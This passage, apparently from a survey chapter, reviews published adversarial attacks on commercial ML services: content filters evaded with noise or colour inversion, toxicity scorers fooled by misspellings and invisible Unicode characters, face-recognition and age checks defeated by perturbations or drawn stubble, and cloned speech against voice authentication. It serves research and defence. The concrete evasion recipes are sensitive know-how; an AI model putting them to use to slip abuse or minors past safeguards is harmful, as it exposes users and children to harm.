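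Attacks that rely only on the returned labels now need far fewer queries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that starts from a pattern based on the image's own textures instead of random noise. It then reverses parts of the pattern and keeps the reversals that bring the decision boundary closer. At ε = 0.05, the attack changed Cloud Vision's answer on every test image, with a median of 21 queries, or about three cents at the 2019 price. The 2.7 million queries in the table were used to produce a chosen label, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But a limit on queries now offers little protection against an attacker who only needs to remove the correct label.

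Two smaller demonstrations support the same conclusion. *PuriDefense* (2024) made an almost imperceptible change to one photograph that removed "dog" from Cloud Vision's top five labels. *GreedyPixel* (2025) lowered the correct label's score on Google's and Amazon's services, sometimes to zero.

### Filters for sexual and violent images

Companies that sell image-labelling services also sell filters that websites use to block sexual or violent pictures. Mistakes in these filters matter more than a wrong label on a teapot, and the person uploading a picture may have a reason to cause them.

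Li and colleagues tested content filters from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Baidu and Alibaba on 300 pictures, 100 each of sexual content, violence and politicians. The filters missed many before any attack. Microsoft's caught 54 of the sexual images, while Google's caught 90 of the sexual images but only 30 of the violent ones. They then attacked only pictures that a filter had caught. Adding salt-and-pepper noise to 10% of the pixels got all the sexual images past Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Turning pictures grey got only 4% of sexual images past Google and 22% past Microsoft.

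The researchers also tried to damage the picture less. They used a separate model to find the person in the image, since changes there had the most effect. For Google's filter, which returns words such as "likely" instead of a number, they painted over the person and then restored pixels for as long as the filter still passed the picture. Like the attack that began with a dog, this one starts from an image that already gets the answer the attacker wants. It worked on 78% of the sexual images, with a median of 660 queries, which would cost about a dollar. The researchers stayed within the companies' free allowances, and the companies acknowledged their reports.

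Smoothing was less effective than Hosseini and colleagues' results had suggested. One standard noise filter reduced the success rate of salt-and-pepper noise on sexual images from 100% to 8% at Amazon and 7% at Alibaba. The rate stayed at 100% at Google and Microsoft because the attackers could add more noise.

*Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of test in July 2026 on filters from Google and Amazon and a newer one from OpenAI, which is built on a general-purpose model. Each filter caught more than 90% of 1,000 unaltered pornographic images. Inverting the colours got 44% of the caught images past Amazon's filter, 6% past Google's and 8% past OpenAI's. Salt-and-pepper noise got 46% past Amazon's and just over 30% past each of the others, even though the researchers limited the noise to keep each picture similar to the original by a set degree.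 Because of that limit, the results can't be compared directly with those from 2019. Google's filter may well have improved, but an uploader willing to post a speckled picture would still get past it about a third of the time. In a wider test of OpenAI's filter, images of self-harm got through more easily than sexual or violent ones.

If a filter misses an unsafe picture, the harm falls on the people who see it, who may be children, and on any moderators who must deal with it afterwards, whereas blocking an innocent picture harms the person who posted it. Websites can shift errors from one group to the other by changing the rating at which they block pictures. Alecci and colleagues counted an image as caught if Google's filter rated it "likely" or "very likely" to be unsafe. A site that also blocked "possible" would probably stop more of the altered pictures, but also more innocent ones,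 such as beach holiday photographs.

Both studies of filters tested only whether a forbidden picture could get through. It also seems feasible to alter a harmless picture so that a filter flags it, since Ilyas and colleagues got a picture with no dog in it labelled "dog". An attacker could then leave the altered picture for someone else to post and be blamed for.

A filter's failure is also not always bad. Baidu and Alibaba sell filters that detect pictures of politicians. Li and colleagues took pictures that these filters had caught, painted over the politician's face and then restored it, which got 82% of the pictures past Baidu's filter and 67% past Alibaba's. They give the example of someone adding insulting slogans to such a picture. Where the state punishes such insults, the person who evades the filter may be the one who most needs protection.

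## Misspellings and invisible characters against the Perspective API and other text services

Websites send comments to the Perspective API, which scores each one between 0 and 1 for how "toxic" it is. Google counts a comment as toxic if it is rude or unreasonable and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched the service in 2017 and offers it for free. The first model learned from comments that panels of ten people had rated. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) reports that the service processed 500 million requests a day in 2021 and that its customers included the New York Times, Vox Media and OpenWeb.

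Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* suggests that websites use the score to give feedback to commenters, help moderators review comments or let readers filter out toxic ones. In 2017 the New York Times planned to run all its comments through Perspective and flag the abusive ones for human moderators. Even if nobody deletes a comment, a high score can therefore delay it, hide it from some readers or, on a site that sorts comments by score, move it to the bottom of the page.

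### "Idiot" and "idiiot"

Perspective's demonstration website opened on 23 February 2017. Four days later, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues at the University of Washington posted *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017), which showed how to get insults past the API. They took nine phrases from the website with toxicity scores between 79% and 91% and disguised the offensive words by doubling a letter, swapping two letters, or adding dots or spaces. The scores fell to between 2% and 20%.

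They also tried the opposite, adding "not" to the original phrases to turn each insult into a denial. The negated phrases still scored between 65% and 84%. The table shows five of the nine phrases.

| Original phrase | Original score | Disguised word | Score when disguised | Score with "not" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "... If you think differently you're an idiot" | 84% | idiiot | 20% | 73% |
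| "They're stupid, it's getting warmer ..." | 86% | st.upid | 2% | 74% |
| "It's stupid and wrong" | 89% | stuipd | 17% | 83% |
| "Anyone who voted for Trump is a moron" | 80% | mo.ron | 13% | 65% |
| "Screw you trump supporters" | 79% | S c r e w | 17% | 68% |

A site with a decision threshold of 70% would have flagged seven of the nine negated phrases and none of the nine disguised insults.

The test was small, and the researchers don't report how many disguises they tried before finding ones that worked. They found that Perspective was fairly robust to random misspellings of offensive words. But a misspelling that worked in one phrase also worked in others, so an abuser could build a list of reliable ones and stop experimenting.

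### How one letter can remove a word

A text model must turn text into numbers before scoring it. It first splits the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters, and looks each one up in a fixed vocabulary. If a token is not in the vocabulary, the software either drops it or replaces it with a general "unknown" marker (Pajola and Conti, 2021, *Fall of Giants*).

Suppose a model knows only the words "you", "are", "an", "idiot" and "not", and counts how often each appears:

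- "you are an idiot" becomes [1, 1, 1, 1, 0]
- "you are an idiiot" becomes [1, 1, 1, 0, 0]
- "you are not an idiot" becomes [1, 1, 1, 1, 1]

Suppose "idiot" has a weight of 3, "not" has a weight of −0.5, every other word has a weight of 0, and the score starts at −1. The three sentences then score 2, −1 and 1.5, which the logistic formula used earlier converts to 88%, 27% and 82%. The extra letter removes the insult from the model's input. The word "not" has little effect because it appears in rude and polite comments alike, so training gives it only a small weight.

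Perspective's model was probably more complex than this, but it made the same kinds of error. Hosseini and colleagues also found that it gave most misspelled and random words the same score, 34%, as it would if it treated them all as unknown.

Many newer models split unfamiliar words into parts that are in their vocabulary. Such a model might split "idiiot" into "id", "ii" and "ot", none of which is an insult. A model that processes single characters has a better chance of detecting the insult, because most of the original word is still there.

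### Changes that readers cannot see

The smallest possible change to a text is one character, so a person reading "idiiot" notices the mistake. A one-character change can also alter the meaning, as in Pajola and Conti's example of "I hate you" and "I ate you". Paraphrases avoid spelling mistakes but often sound odd. A visible change may not matter to someone posting abuse, since the insult still reaches its target. It matters more if the text also has to get past a moderator or a spelling checker.

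Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, found a way to make changes that readers can't see. They used Unicode, the standard that gives each letter, symbol and formatting command its own number. Two texts can look identical on a screen but consist of different numbers, and a model works from the numbers. The researchers tried four techniques:

- Invisible characters take up no space on the screen but can split a word in two for the model.
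- Look-alike characters, such as the Cyrillic "а", replace ordinary letters.
- Reordering commands display characters in a different order from the one in which the computer stores them.
- Deletion commands hide extra characters from the reader but leave them in the model's input.

These changes are imperceptible only if the software displays them as intended. Some fonts show look-alike letters differently, and most programs leave out deleted characters when copying text. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested whether the first two techniques survive delivery to a phone. Both survived over ordinary text messages and the newer RCS standard, and the messages looked the same on Android phones and iPhones.

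### Results by service

Boucher and colleagues tested five open-source models and three commercial services: Google Translate, Microsoft's translator and Perspective. Every system was vulnerable to at least three of the four techniques. On an open-source toxicity model from IBM, up to five changes per sentence reduced performance by as much as 75%, although invisible characters had no effect. In one toxicity test, the score for "You are a coward and a fool" fell from 96.8% to 8.2%. Google Translate translated "paypal" written with one Cyrillic letter as the Russian word for "father". The commercial tests used only 50 sentences for Perspective and 20 for the translators.

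As in the digit attacks, hiding the scores would give little protection. In a targeted attack on a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, Boucher and colleagues got the label they wanted 80.0% of the time when they could see the scores and 79.6% when they saw only the label. (With three possible labels, unaltered text would give the "wanted" one about a third of the time.)

Pajola and Conti tested invisible characters on more services. They inserted the characters into the negative words of 1,094 hateful tweets, either one in the middle of each word or one between every pair of adjacent letters. The table gives the median scores for toxicity or offensiveness (first two rows) and for negative sentiment (the rest).

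| Service | Unaltered | One per word | Between all letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Perspective | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Amazon Comprehend | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Google Cloud Natural Language | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| IBM Watson Natural Language Understanding | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Microsoft Text Analytics | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

The attack affected 11 of the 12 services tested, eight of them strongly. Only Amazon Comprehend was unaffected. All four companies' translators made mistakes, and Google's turned "I wanna kill you" into the Italian for "I love you". Perspective resisted the attack fairly well, since a site with a threshold of 0.8 would still have flagged more than half of the altered tweets. Two services from the same company could differ greatly in how vulnerable they were, as Microsoft's did.

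Pajola and Conti suspect that the more resistant services read text character by character and ignore unknown characters. Their own models support this. A network that read whole words and dropped unknown ones mistook 7% of negative tweets for positive ones before the attack and 38% after it. The attack did not raise the error rate of a network that read characters and dropped unknown ones.

In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that fixed vocabularies are vulnerable to misspellings and describe a new Google model that reads the individual bytes of a text instead. They tested it on comments with letters replaced by symbols, such as "a" by "@". It did better than the existing Perspective model and two others at every level of disguise, though all four got worse as the disguise increased. Google launched the new model for ten additional languages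 in December 2021 but kept English on the old system at that point.

### Cleaning the input

The simplest defence against invisible characters is to remove them before the text reaches the model. When Pajola and Conti did this for an open-source sentiment tool, the scores returned to normal. Ordinary English does not need these characters, but Persian and some other languages use them, so a service with customers around the world cannot simply delete them all.

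Before scoring, services can also put reordered text into its displayed order and apply deletion commands. Look-alike letters are harder to handle because Unicode contains so many of them. Boucher and colleagues turned the text into an image and read it back with character-recognition software, so that the model would receive roughly what a person sees. On a translation model, this stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used look-alikes. It also lowered the quality score for translations of ordinary text by 6.2%, because the software sometimes misread the images.

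None of this corrects "idiiot", which consists entirely of ordinary letters. Hosseini and colleagues suggest a spelling checker, but warn that it could lead the system to flag more harmless comments. They also suggest temporarily blocking users who repeatedly fail the toxicity check. This would slow down someone searching for a disguise that works, but also block an honest user who keeps rewording a comment that the system misjudged.

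### "Not an idiot", nine years later

Cleaning the text does not help with negated phrases either, because the input is already correct. In *Not-in-Perspective*, Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026) retested the first phrase from Hosseini and colleagues' test. With "not an idiot" at the end, it scored 80%, compared with 73% in 2017. They then added "not" before the offensive words in 800 toxic comments. At a 50% threshold, Perspective rated only 0.3% of the results as non-toxic.

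That figure exaggerates the problem. The researchers used Perspective's own scores to help choose which words to negate. They also counted every altered comment as harmless, although some toxic comments contain further abuse that a few added "nots" would leave in place. The test may also be several years old, since the paper cites web pages last visited in April 2022.

Their remedy splits a comment into parts and scores each one separately. If "not" applies to a part with a toxicity score s above 0.5, the method replaces s with 1 − s, so a score of 0.93 for "an idiot" becomes 0.07. It then averages the parts, giving longer ones more weight. This version and a similar one classified between 82% and 87% of the negated comments correctly. But the test contained no comments that the researchers counted as toxic, so a filter that passed every comment would have scored 100%. The method could also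 give attackers a new way to disguise insults, since "you are not just an idiot" contains "not" but is still an insult.

### The end of Perspective

Google will close Perspective after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* explains that AI has advanced, demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen, and Jigsaw is turning to other challenges. It does not mention adversarial attacks. Jigsaw will not help customers move to another service.

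In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service and argue that researchers should build and govern their own measurement tools. Google retrained the model without publishing a record of the changes or letting users stay on an old version. When other researchers rescored a standard collection of text prompts with a later version, the number rated toxic fell by 49%. The system also read only the first 501 characters of a comment, a limit missing from its published documentation. Once the service closes, nobody will be able to check old results by scoring the same text again.

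Publishers faced the same problem. A newspaper that kept its threshold at 0.7 could start holding back different comments after an update, even though no one there had decided to.

### Comments held back by mistake

People who post abuse can try different spellings until one gets through, but people writing in good faith have no reason to do this, so they are more exposed to the filter's ordinary errors. In Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which Perspective penalised people for replying to hate speech or reclaiming slurs used against them. *Toxic Bias* found that Perspective gave German text significantly higher toxicity scores than text in other languages. Switching to a competitor may not help, because *Watching the Watchers* (2024) found biases concerning LGBTQ+ people in all the commercial moderation services it audited.

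The EU does not list comment moderation as a high-risk use of AI, but its Digital Services Act gives authors some protection. If a service that hosts users' posts removes, hides or demotes a post for being illegal or breaking its rules, it must generally give the author its reasons and disclose any use of automation in the decision. Online platforms must also accept complaints free of charge for at least six months, and cannot let software alone decide them. If the complaint fails, the author can go to an independent dispute body, although its decision does not bind the platform. People who report a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up, so the target of a disguised insult has a remedy too.

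These rights are weaker where publishers used Perspective. Small companies are mostly exempt from the complaint rules. Under the Act's preamble, a newspaper's comment section may also be too minor a feature to make the newspaper an online platform, so a reader could be entitled to an explanation but not to an appeal. It is less clear whether readers are entitled to an explanation when their comments are only waiting for a moderator.

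A toxicity score is a weak explanation because the publisher cannot see how a closed model arrived at it and may get a different score after the next update. Whoever reviews the complaint needs to read the comment itself.

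## Attacks on face-recognition services

Face-recognition services, such as the one behind Uber's selfie check, score how alike two faces are. To get a wrong answer, an attacker must either make two photographs of the same person score as different people or make photographs of two different people score as the same person.

### From photograph to score

The software first finds the face in a photograph and locates a few landmarks on it, usually five. It rotates, scales and crops the picture so that the landmarks fall in standard positions. A neural network then turns the result into a vector, a list of between 128 and 1,024 numbers in current models. Developers train the network so that two photographs of one person give vectors that point in nearly the same direction, while photographs of different people do not. (Voice checks compare recordings in a similar way.)

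The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose each vector had only two numbers and a length of 1. If one photograph gives (0.6, 0.8) and another gives (0.8, 0.6), the cosine is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, so the faces are very similar. A third photograph that gives (−0.8, 0.6) has a cosine of 0 with the first.

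Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, a set of robustness tests for face recognition, write the comparison as a distance. Two photographs x₁ and x₂ match if

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖² < δ

where f(x) is the vector for a photograph and δ is the decision threshold. For vectors of length 1, this distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine, so it is 0.08 for the first pair above and 2 for the second. Commercial services usually convert the result to a confidence score on a scale of their own.

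Services use these comparisons for two tasks. Verification compares two photographs to check that a person is who they claim to be, as when someone unlocks a phone. Identification compares a new photograph, called the probe, with a gallery of stored photographs to find out who the person is. European law treats the two tasks differently. False matches also accumulate in identification because each search compares the probe with many photographs. If a threshold wrongly accepts 1% of strangers, a search through 500 strangers will produce five false matches on average.

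### How the threshold trades one error for another

Suppose five people take genuine selfies, which score 0.85, 0.78, 0.70, 0.62 and 0.48 against their stored photographs. Five strangers try to use the same accounts and score 0.52, 0.41, 0.30, 0.22 and 0.10. The table shows the results at three thresholds. Its last two columns show how far an attacker would have to lower the genuine 0.70 to stop it from matching, and how far they would have to raise the stranger's 0.30 to make it match.

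| Threshold | Genuine users rejected | Strangers accepted | Fall needed to avoid a match | Rise needed to impersonate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.65 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The highest threshold keeps out every stranger but rejects two honest users. It also makes it very easy to deliberately avoid a match, which researchers call dodging.

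In face verification, dodging starts from a matching pair and impersonation from a non-matching one, so the rule that a targeted attack is at least as hard as an untargeted one does not apply. Yang and colleagues conclude that impersonation is harder overall. But when they had full access to the model, one standard attack needed a smaller perturbation to impersonate than to dodge on 14 of the 15 models they tested.

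An attacker can also make a face-recognition system fail to match someone else. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an authorised user who is denied access because the system fails to match an altered image of them.

### Stopping a service from recognising someone

Most tests on commercial services have tried to prevent a match, often to protect the people in the photographs. In *Face-Off*, Chandrasekaran, Gao and colleagues (2021) used substitute models to alter pictures of celebrities. They then multiplied each perturbation by a constant, which made it transfer better but also made it easier to see. In August 2018 they tested pictures of Matt Damon, altered to look like Leonardo DiCaprio to a substitute model, on Microsoft's Azure Face, Amazon's Rekognition and the Chinese service Face++. With a large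 enough perturbation, all three stopped matching the pictures to Damon. Face++ was the most resistant, and in one version of the attack it required a perturbation about twice as large as Azure did.

The researchers sent the same pictures to all three services two years later, and the attack still worked, to varying degrees.

In a wider test with six celebrities, they counted how often the right person was among a service's three best matches. When they multiplied the perturbation by 1.8, this happened 96% of the time on Face++, 95% on Rekognition and 78% on Azure. At 8.2, the figures were 22%, 35% and 6%. Strong protection therefore required heavy changes, which users may not accept. In a survey, 40% of participants had no problem with uploading at least one altered portrait, but those portraits used multipliers of only 1.4 to 2.4. (The comparison is rough, because the survey pictures came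 from a different substitute model.)

*LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021) presents a web tool that alters people's photographs before they post them. If a company later collects the altered photographs for its gallery, a new picture of the person, perhaps from a security camera, should fail to match them. The tool searches for a perturbation that moves the vector representing the face far from its original position in four substitute models at once, while keeping the picture visually similar to the original. It also accounts for face detection and alignment, and for blurring that might remove the perturbation.

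The researchers tested the attack on Rekognition using a gallery of photographs of 530 known people and a large number of strangers. They altered all the gallery photographs of 100 people, then searched for them with unaltered ones. The alterations reduced the share of searches in which Rekognition ranked the right person first from 93.7% to 0.6%. Police often look through a list of candidates, so the researchers also checked the 50 best matches, which included the right person in only 2.4% of searches.

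In *ReFace*, Hussain, Huster and colleagues (2022) altered the probe instead. They trained a neural network to produce a perturbation in a single step, about 10,000 times faster than a standard attack that repeatedly adjusts each picture, and fast enough for live video. They limited the change to 0.03, or about 8 of the 255 brightness steps. They tested search on a gallery of 500 people and verification on 1,000 pairs of photographs, half of them pairs of the same person.

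| Test | Photograph altered | Service and measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherepanova and colleagues | Gallery | Rekognition search, right person first | 93.7% | 0.6% |
| | Gallery | Azure search, right person first | 90.5% | 0.1% |
| Hussain and colleagues | Probe | Rekognition search, right person first | 82.0% | 16.4% |
| | One of each pair | Azure verification, all pairs | 91.0% | 50.1% |
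| | One of each pair | Azure verification, same person only | 83.0% | 2.1% |
| | One of each pair | Rekognition verification, all pairs | 95.5% | 64.7% |
| | One of each pair | Rekognition verification, same person only | 91.0% | 30.2% |

Azure's accuracy of 50.1% is about what guessing would give, because the service rejected almost every pair. It recognised only 2.1% of the pairs that showed the same person, which means it still correctly rejected about 98% of the pairs that showed different people. The attack would lock out genuine users without letting strangers in.

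### Why published protection rates can mislead

Tests of tools that protect against face recognition can give very different results. *Fawkes* (2020) reports that the tool of that name gave 100% protection against Azure, but that its normal setting gave none against Face++. When Cherepanova and colleagues tested Fawkes at its highest setting, Azure still ranked the right person first in 74.2% of searches and Rekognition did so in 77.5%. They note that the original test used a gallery of only 50 images.

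In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) examined thirteen protection methods published since 2021 and found only one whose tests aligned the faces first, as working services do. Most of the other tests shrank the whole photograph or cropped a box around the face, so they measured protection on images that a real service would never process.

The researchers then ran altered photographs through realistic detection and alignment. The share that avoided a match fell from 54.8% to 24.3% for a standard transfer attack, but only from 92.9% to 86.0% for their own attack. On three newer models that neither attack had used as a substitute, the standard attack lost at least 90% of its protection. Most of the loss disappeared when they included alignment in calculating the perturbation. LowKey already does this, which may help explain its strong results.

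Ten of the thirteen methods also relied on the same four thresholds. These were meant to accept 1% of strangers, but accepted between 2.3% and 5.4% when the software received whole photographs. A threshold set too low makes impersonation look easier than it is and dodging look harder.

### New faces that match a real person

In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) generated new faces instead of altering existing photographs. A service would match these faces to a chosen person, even though a human would see someone else, perhaps of a different gender. The attack has no perturbation budget because there is no original picture to stay close to.

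The attack works because models place faces that share a trait, such as being male, in a limited region of the space of possible vectors. A face generated from the point in the male region closest to a woman's vector will look male but may still match her. If the region has k dimensions out of d, the average cosine between a person's vector and the closest point is about √(k/d). With k = 100, as in the experiments, and d = 512, this is 0.44, which is above a typical match threshold of about 0.34.

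An attacker who cannot see the service's vectors can still locate the target's vector by asking how similar the target is to 100 prepared faces. The similarity scores fix its position, much as distances to known landmarks fix a point on a map. The attacker can send all 100 images in one batch because none depends on an earlier answer. A defence that detects gradual adjustments to a picture would therefore miss this attack.

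At the default threshold of 0.8 on Amazon's CompareFaces service, the generated face both matched the target and showed the chosen trait in 93.9% of attempts in the most successful of eight main test conditions, and in 66.6% in the least successful. At 0.99, the threshold Amazon recommends for law enforcement, the highest success rate across the eight conditions was 13.7%. On a different collection, made up of celebrity photographs, between 9% and 41% of attempts succeeded at 0.99, depending on the trait.

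In addition to the batch of 100 images, the researchers needed the service's scores for every pair of prepared faces, up to 10,000 comparisons, to correct for the faces' resemblance to one another. An attacker can reuse these scores for every target. Without the correction, the success rate in the best condition fell to 69.3%.

Kim and colleagues then tried the attack on dating apps. They made false profile pictures from their own selfies, uploaded them to Bumble, Badoo and Tinder, and completed the apps' live face checks as themselves. The false profiles received verification badges, although the attack was only partly effective on Tinder. A live check can stop someone from passing with a photograph of another person, but in this attack a real person faced the camera and only the profile picture was false. The badge could help a romance scammer win a victim's trust.

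This attack requires more prepared faces when the threshold is stricter. The number must be at least dτ², where τ is the threshold expressed as a cosine. With d = 512, a threshold of 0.34 requires about 60 faces and a threshold of 0.5 requires 128. Raising the threshold on an existing model makes it reject too many genuine users, so the researchers trained a prototype for a higher threshold from the start, which reduced the attack's success by over 80%.

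Yang and colleagues found that adversarial training made attacks harder but recognition less accurate. The smallest perturbation that let a typical face dodge a match rose from between one and two brightness steps to about ten, while accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from about 99% to 91%. A buyer may have trouble telling whether a provider has accepted lower accuracy in return for this protection. Tremoço and colleagues note that NIST's large face-recognition evaluation does not explicitly test for adversarial attacks.

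### Drawn stubble and automatic age checks

Some online platforms estimate a user's age from a photograph to enforce a minimum age, which is 13 on Instagram and Facebook. These checks use a threshold to turn the estimate into a decision, as systems that compare two faces do. A child reportedly fooled one of these checks with a fake moustache. After that report, in *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested seven models on pictures of children, using simple drawing software to add stubble, a moustache, eye makeup or lipstick.

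In one example, drawn stubble made four of the seven models estimate that a six-year-old was at least 13, and red lipstick did the same with five. Across three collections of photographs, stubble reversed an average of 20.8% of the answers that had correctly placed a child under 13, compared with 9.9% for lipstick, 4.8% for eye makeup and 2.5% for the moustache. Stubble reversed up to 61% of correct answers in the most vulnerable model and at most 7.3% in the most resistant. Without any alteration, the models wrongly estimated that about 12% of the children, on average, were at least 13.

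These changes are obvious, and any limit on how much pixels may change would exclude them. They still fit the definition of an adversarial example, because an adult looking at the picture would see a child. Making a change invisible helps if someone might inspect the picture, or if the person wants to post it afterwards, as LowKey's users do. Neither reason applies to a child facing a fully automatic check. The child is limited in practice by what they can draw and how many attempts the site allows, which tests with tiny perturbations don't measure.

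A human reviewer would be especially useful here, since they would see from the stubble both the child's age and the attempt to hide it. If the perturbation were invisible, a reviewer might correct the answer without realising that anyone had tampered with the picture.

People also wear lipstick and eye makeup without trying to deceive anyone. Both reversed more answers for girls than for boys, and eye makeup reversed 4.8% of answers for girls and 2.4% for boys. Stubble affected Indian children most, reversing 24.0% of answers, compared with 13.9% for East Asian children. The check therefore protects some groups of children less well than others.

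Modest retraining improved the models. On one collection of pictures, a training method designed to reduce bias cut the error that stubble caused in the most vulnerable model to 3.7%, compared with 34.3% for ordinary training on the same pictures. Altered pictures made up 1% of the underage training examples.

Sarridis and colleagues tested publicly available models, not the services that platforms use. Platforms may also consider other signals, such as account activity. Real makeup might work better or worse than a drawing. More realistic AI-generated beards reversed 36.3% of correct answers, and AI-generated moustaches reversed 15.7%, so the crude drawings may understate the problem.

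### Attacks as protection from surveillance

A child who passes an age check defeats a system meant to protect children. In *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) discuss systems that people have good reason to resist. They argue that governments, employers and landlords often use face recognition on people who have no say in it and cannot opt out. Security researchers call anyone who interferes with such a system an attacker. The system cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so a defence that stops one will also stop the other.

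Adversarial attacks have uses besides hiding one's own face. A photographer could alter pictures of a protest before posting them, so that software cannot identify the people in them. Someone could use an attack to learn whether a particular photograph was in a model's training data, and so whether they have grounds to sue the company. Researchers could extract a hidden credit model to check whether it relies on race or gender. If companies make their models resistant to all such attacks, they also prevent these uses.

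Albert and colleagues also describe how an arms race could make surveillance worse. Protesters wear masks, so the state adopts software that recognises partly covered faces. Protesters switch to patterned clothing and then to specially printed glasses, and the state eventually identifies people by their irises or the way they walk. Albert and colleagues admit the scenario may seem far-fetched. It also partly undermines their case, because each successful attack gives the state a reason to adopt more intrusive surveillance.

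The argument concerns technical defences, but it also applies to law. A rule that required every face-recognition system to resist attack would also strengthen systems that track dissidents, and a ban on altering inputs could make those dissidents criminals.

However, the same weakness can also harm people who are not under surveillance. Someone who impersonates a bank customer can take that customer's money, so a more robust check benefits the customer. One answer is to require strong defences in checks that protect a person's own account but not in searches of a crowd. This would be hard to enforce if providers sell both functions through the same API, built on the same model. Albert and colleagues argue that vendors should investigate how customers use their systems, refuse customers with poor human rights records and not help them to block protesters' attacks. They concede that similar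 voluntary measures have struggled to stop the abuse of spyware.

### Altered photographs lose their protection

A more practical reply is that tools such as Fawkes and LowKey cannot protect people for long. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, point out that users must choose a perturbation before they post a photograph. A company that copies the picture can then improve its model for years, while the user can no longer change the copy. Faces change slowly enough that a photograph taken at 20 can still identify someone at 30.

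Researchers used pictures of 530 celebrities to test public tools that alter photographs to prevent face recognition. When one person altered all of their online photographs, an ordinary model failed to recognise new pictures of them 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for people who had altered nothing. The researchers then ran other people's photographs through the same tools and retrained the model on the altered and unaltered versions. Its error rate for people who had used the tools fell to that of the average user.

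A company could also wait for a model that the altered pictures do not fool. A version of Fawkes from April 2021 completely defeated the model it targeted but failed against MagFace, which had appeared a month earlier. LowKey defeated MagFace but failed against a model that the researchers had adapted from CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI. Users could not regain protection by switching tools. When a person had altered half of their pictures with the original Fawkes and half with the new version, the model that the new version targeted failed only 6% of the time.

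A single unaltered photograph online could greatly reduce the tools' protection, and most people already have one. The researchers could also detect altered pictures with 99.8% accuracy, so using the tools might attract police attention. They worry most about people who trust the tools and so post photographs they would otherwise have kept private.

The evidence against Fawkes is stronger than the evidence against LowKey, because no commercial service was known to use the CLIP-based model that defeated LowKey. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' pictures also still worked against three commercial services after two years, so new models do not always remove the protection. But a photograph may stay online for decades, and users cannot tell when its protection has ended.

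This reply applies to photographs that people post in advance. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage shifts to people who change their appearance in front of a camera, because they can respond to the system already in use. A protester's glasses need to work only for an afternoon, and an attack that uncovers discrimination in a credit model only once. The researchers conclude that people whose photographs are already online need laws restricting face recognition.

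## The attack on Amazon's voice authentication service

Some banks check customers' voices much as Uber checks drivers' faces, by comparing a new recording with one they already hold. Citibank and the UK bank First Direct have both used voice checks, and call centres use them to spare callers security questions. Amazon launched its own voice authentication service, Amazon Connect Voice ID, in 2021. In *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (2023), Kassis and Hengartner attacked it and several other systems with synthetic speech that they had altered to pass as human.

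### The two parts of a voice check

The first part is speaker verification, which establishes whose voice is on the line. It works like face verification, but the list of numbers, called a voiceprint, reflects features such as pitch and rhythm. According to AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer*, Voice ID needed 30 seconds of speech to enrol a caller and, by default, 10 seconds to verify one. Callers did not have to repeat a set phrase, because the software could analyse their speech while they explained why they were calling. The call centre chose the decision threshold, a whole number from 0 to 100 according to AWS's *AuthenticationConfiguration*.

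Human mimics rarely fool speaker verification, but voice-cloning software often does, since it reproduces the features that a voiceprint records. Providers therefore added a countermeasure, a classifier trained to tell live human speech from machine-made or replayed speech. Voice ID eventually had one too, which produced a separate risk score, also from 0 to 100, according to AWS's *VoiceSpoofingRisk*. But call centres received this score only if they had switched on fraud detection, so those using authentication alone got no warning about cloned voices.

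Stricter systems also ask the caller to say a random phrase and use speech-to-text software to check the words, so that an old recording of the customer won't work. Kassis and Hengartner write the full test for a recording x as

verification(x) ∧ countermeasure(x) ∧ text(x)

where ∧ means "and". The attacker has to pass all three with the same recording. A change that hides the signs of a machine is useless if it also garbles the words or makes the voice sound like someone else's.

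### Hiding the signs of a machine

Kassis and Hengartner assumed that the attacker would see only "accept" or "reject", have a few seconds to respond, and get three to six attempts before a lockout. These conditions rule out the attacks on Cloud Vision that required thousands of queries. The attacker does need recordings of the victim, which the researchers estimated at about 15 minutes of audio that a determined attacker could collect from social media or conference calls. To attack a banking app, the attacker would also need the victim's PIN and a phone modified to accept audio files in place of microphone input, but an attack over an ordinary phone line requires neither.

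Transfer from a substitute model worked badly here, though it seems the obvious method when an attacker has so few attempts. Countermeasures that random noise could already confuse accepted up to 55% of the altered recordings, while the four most robust to noise accepted less than 4%.

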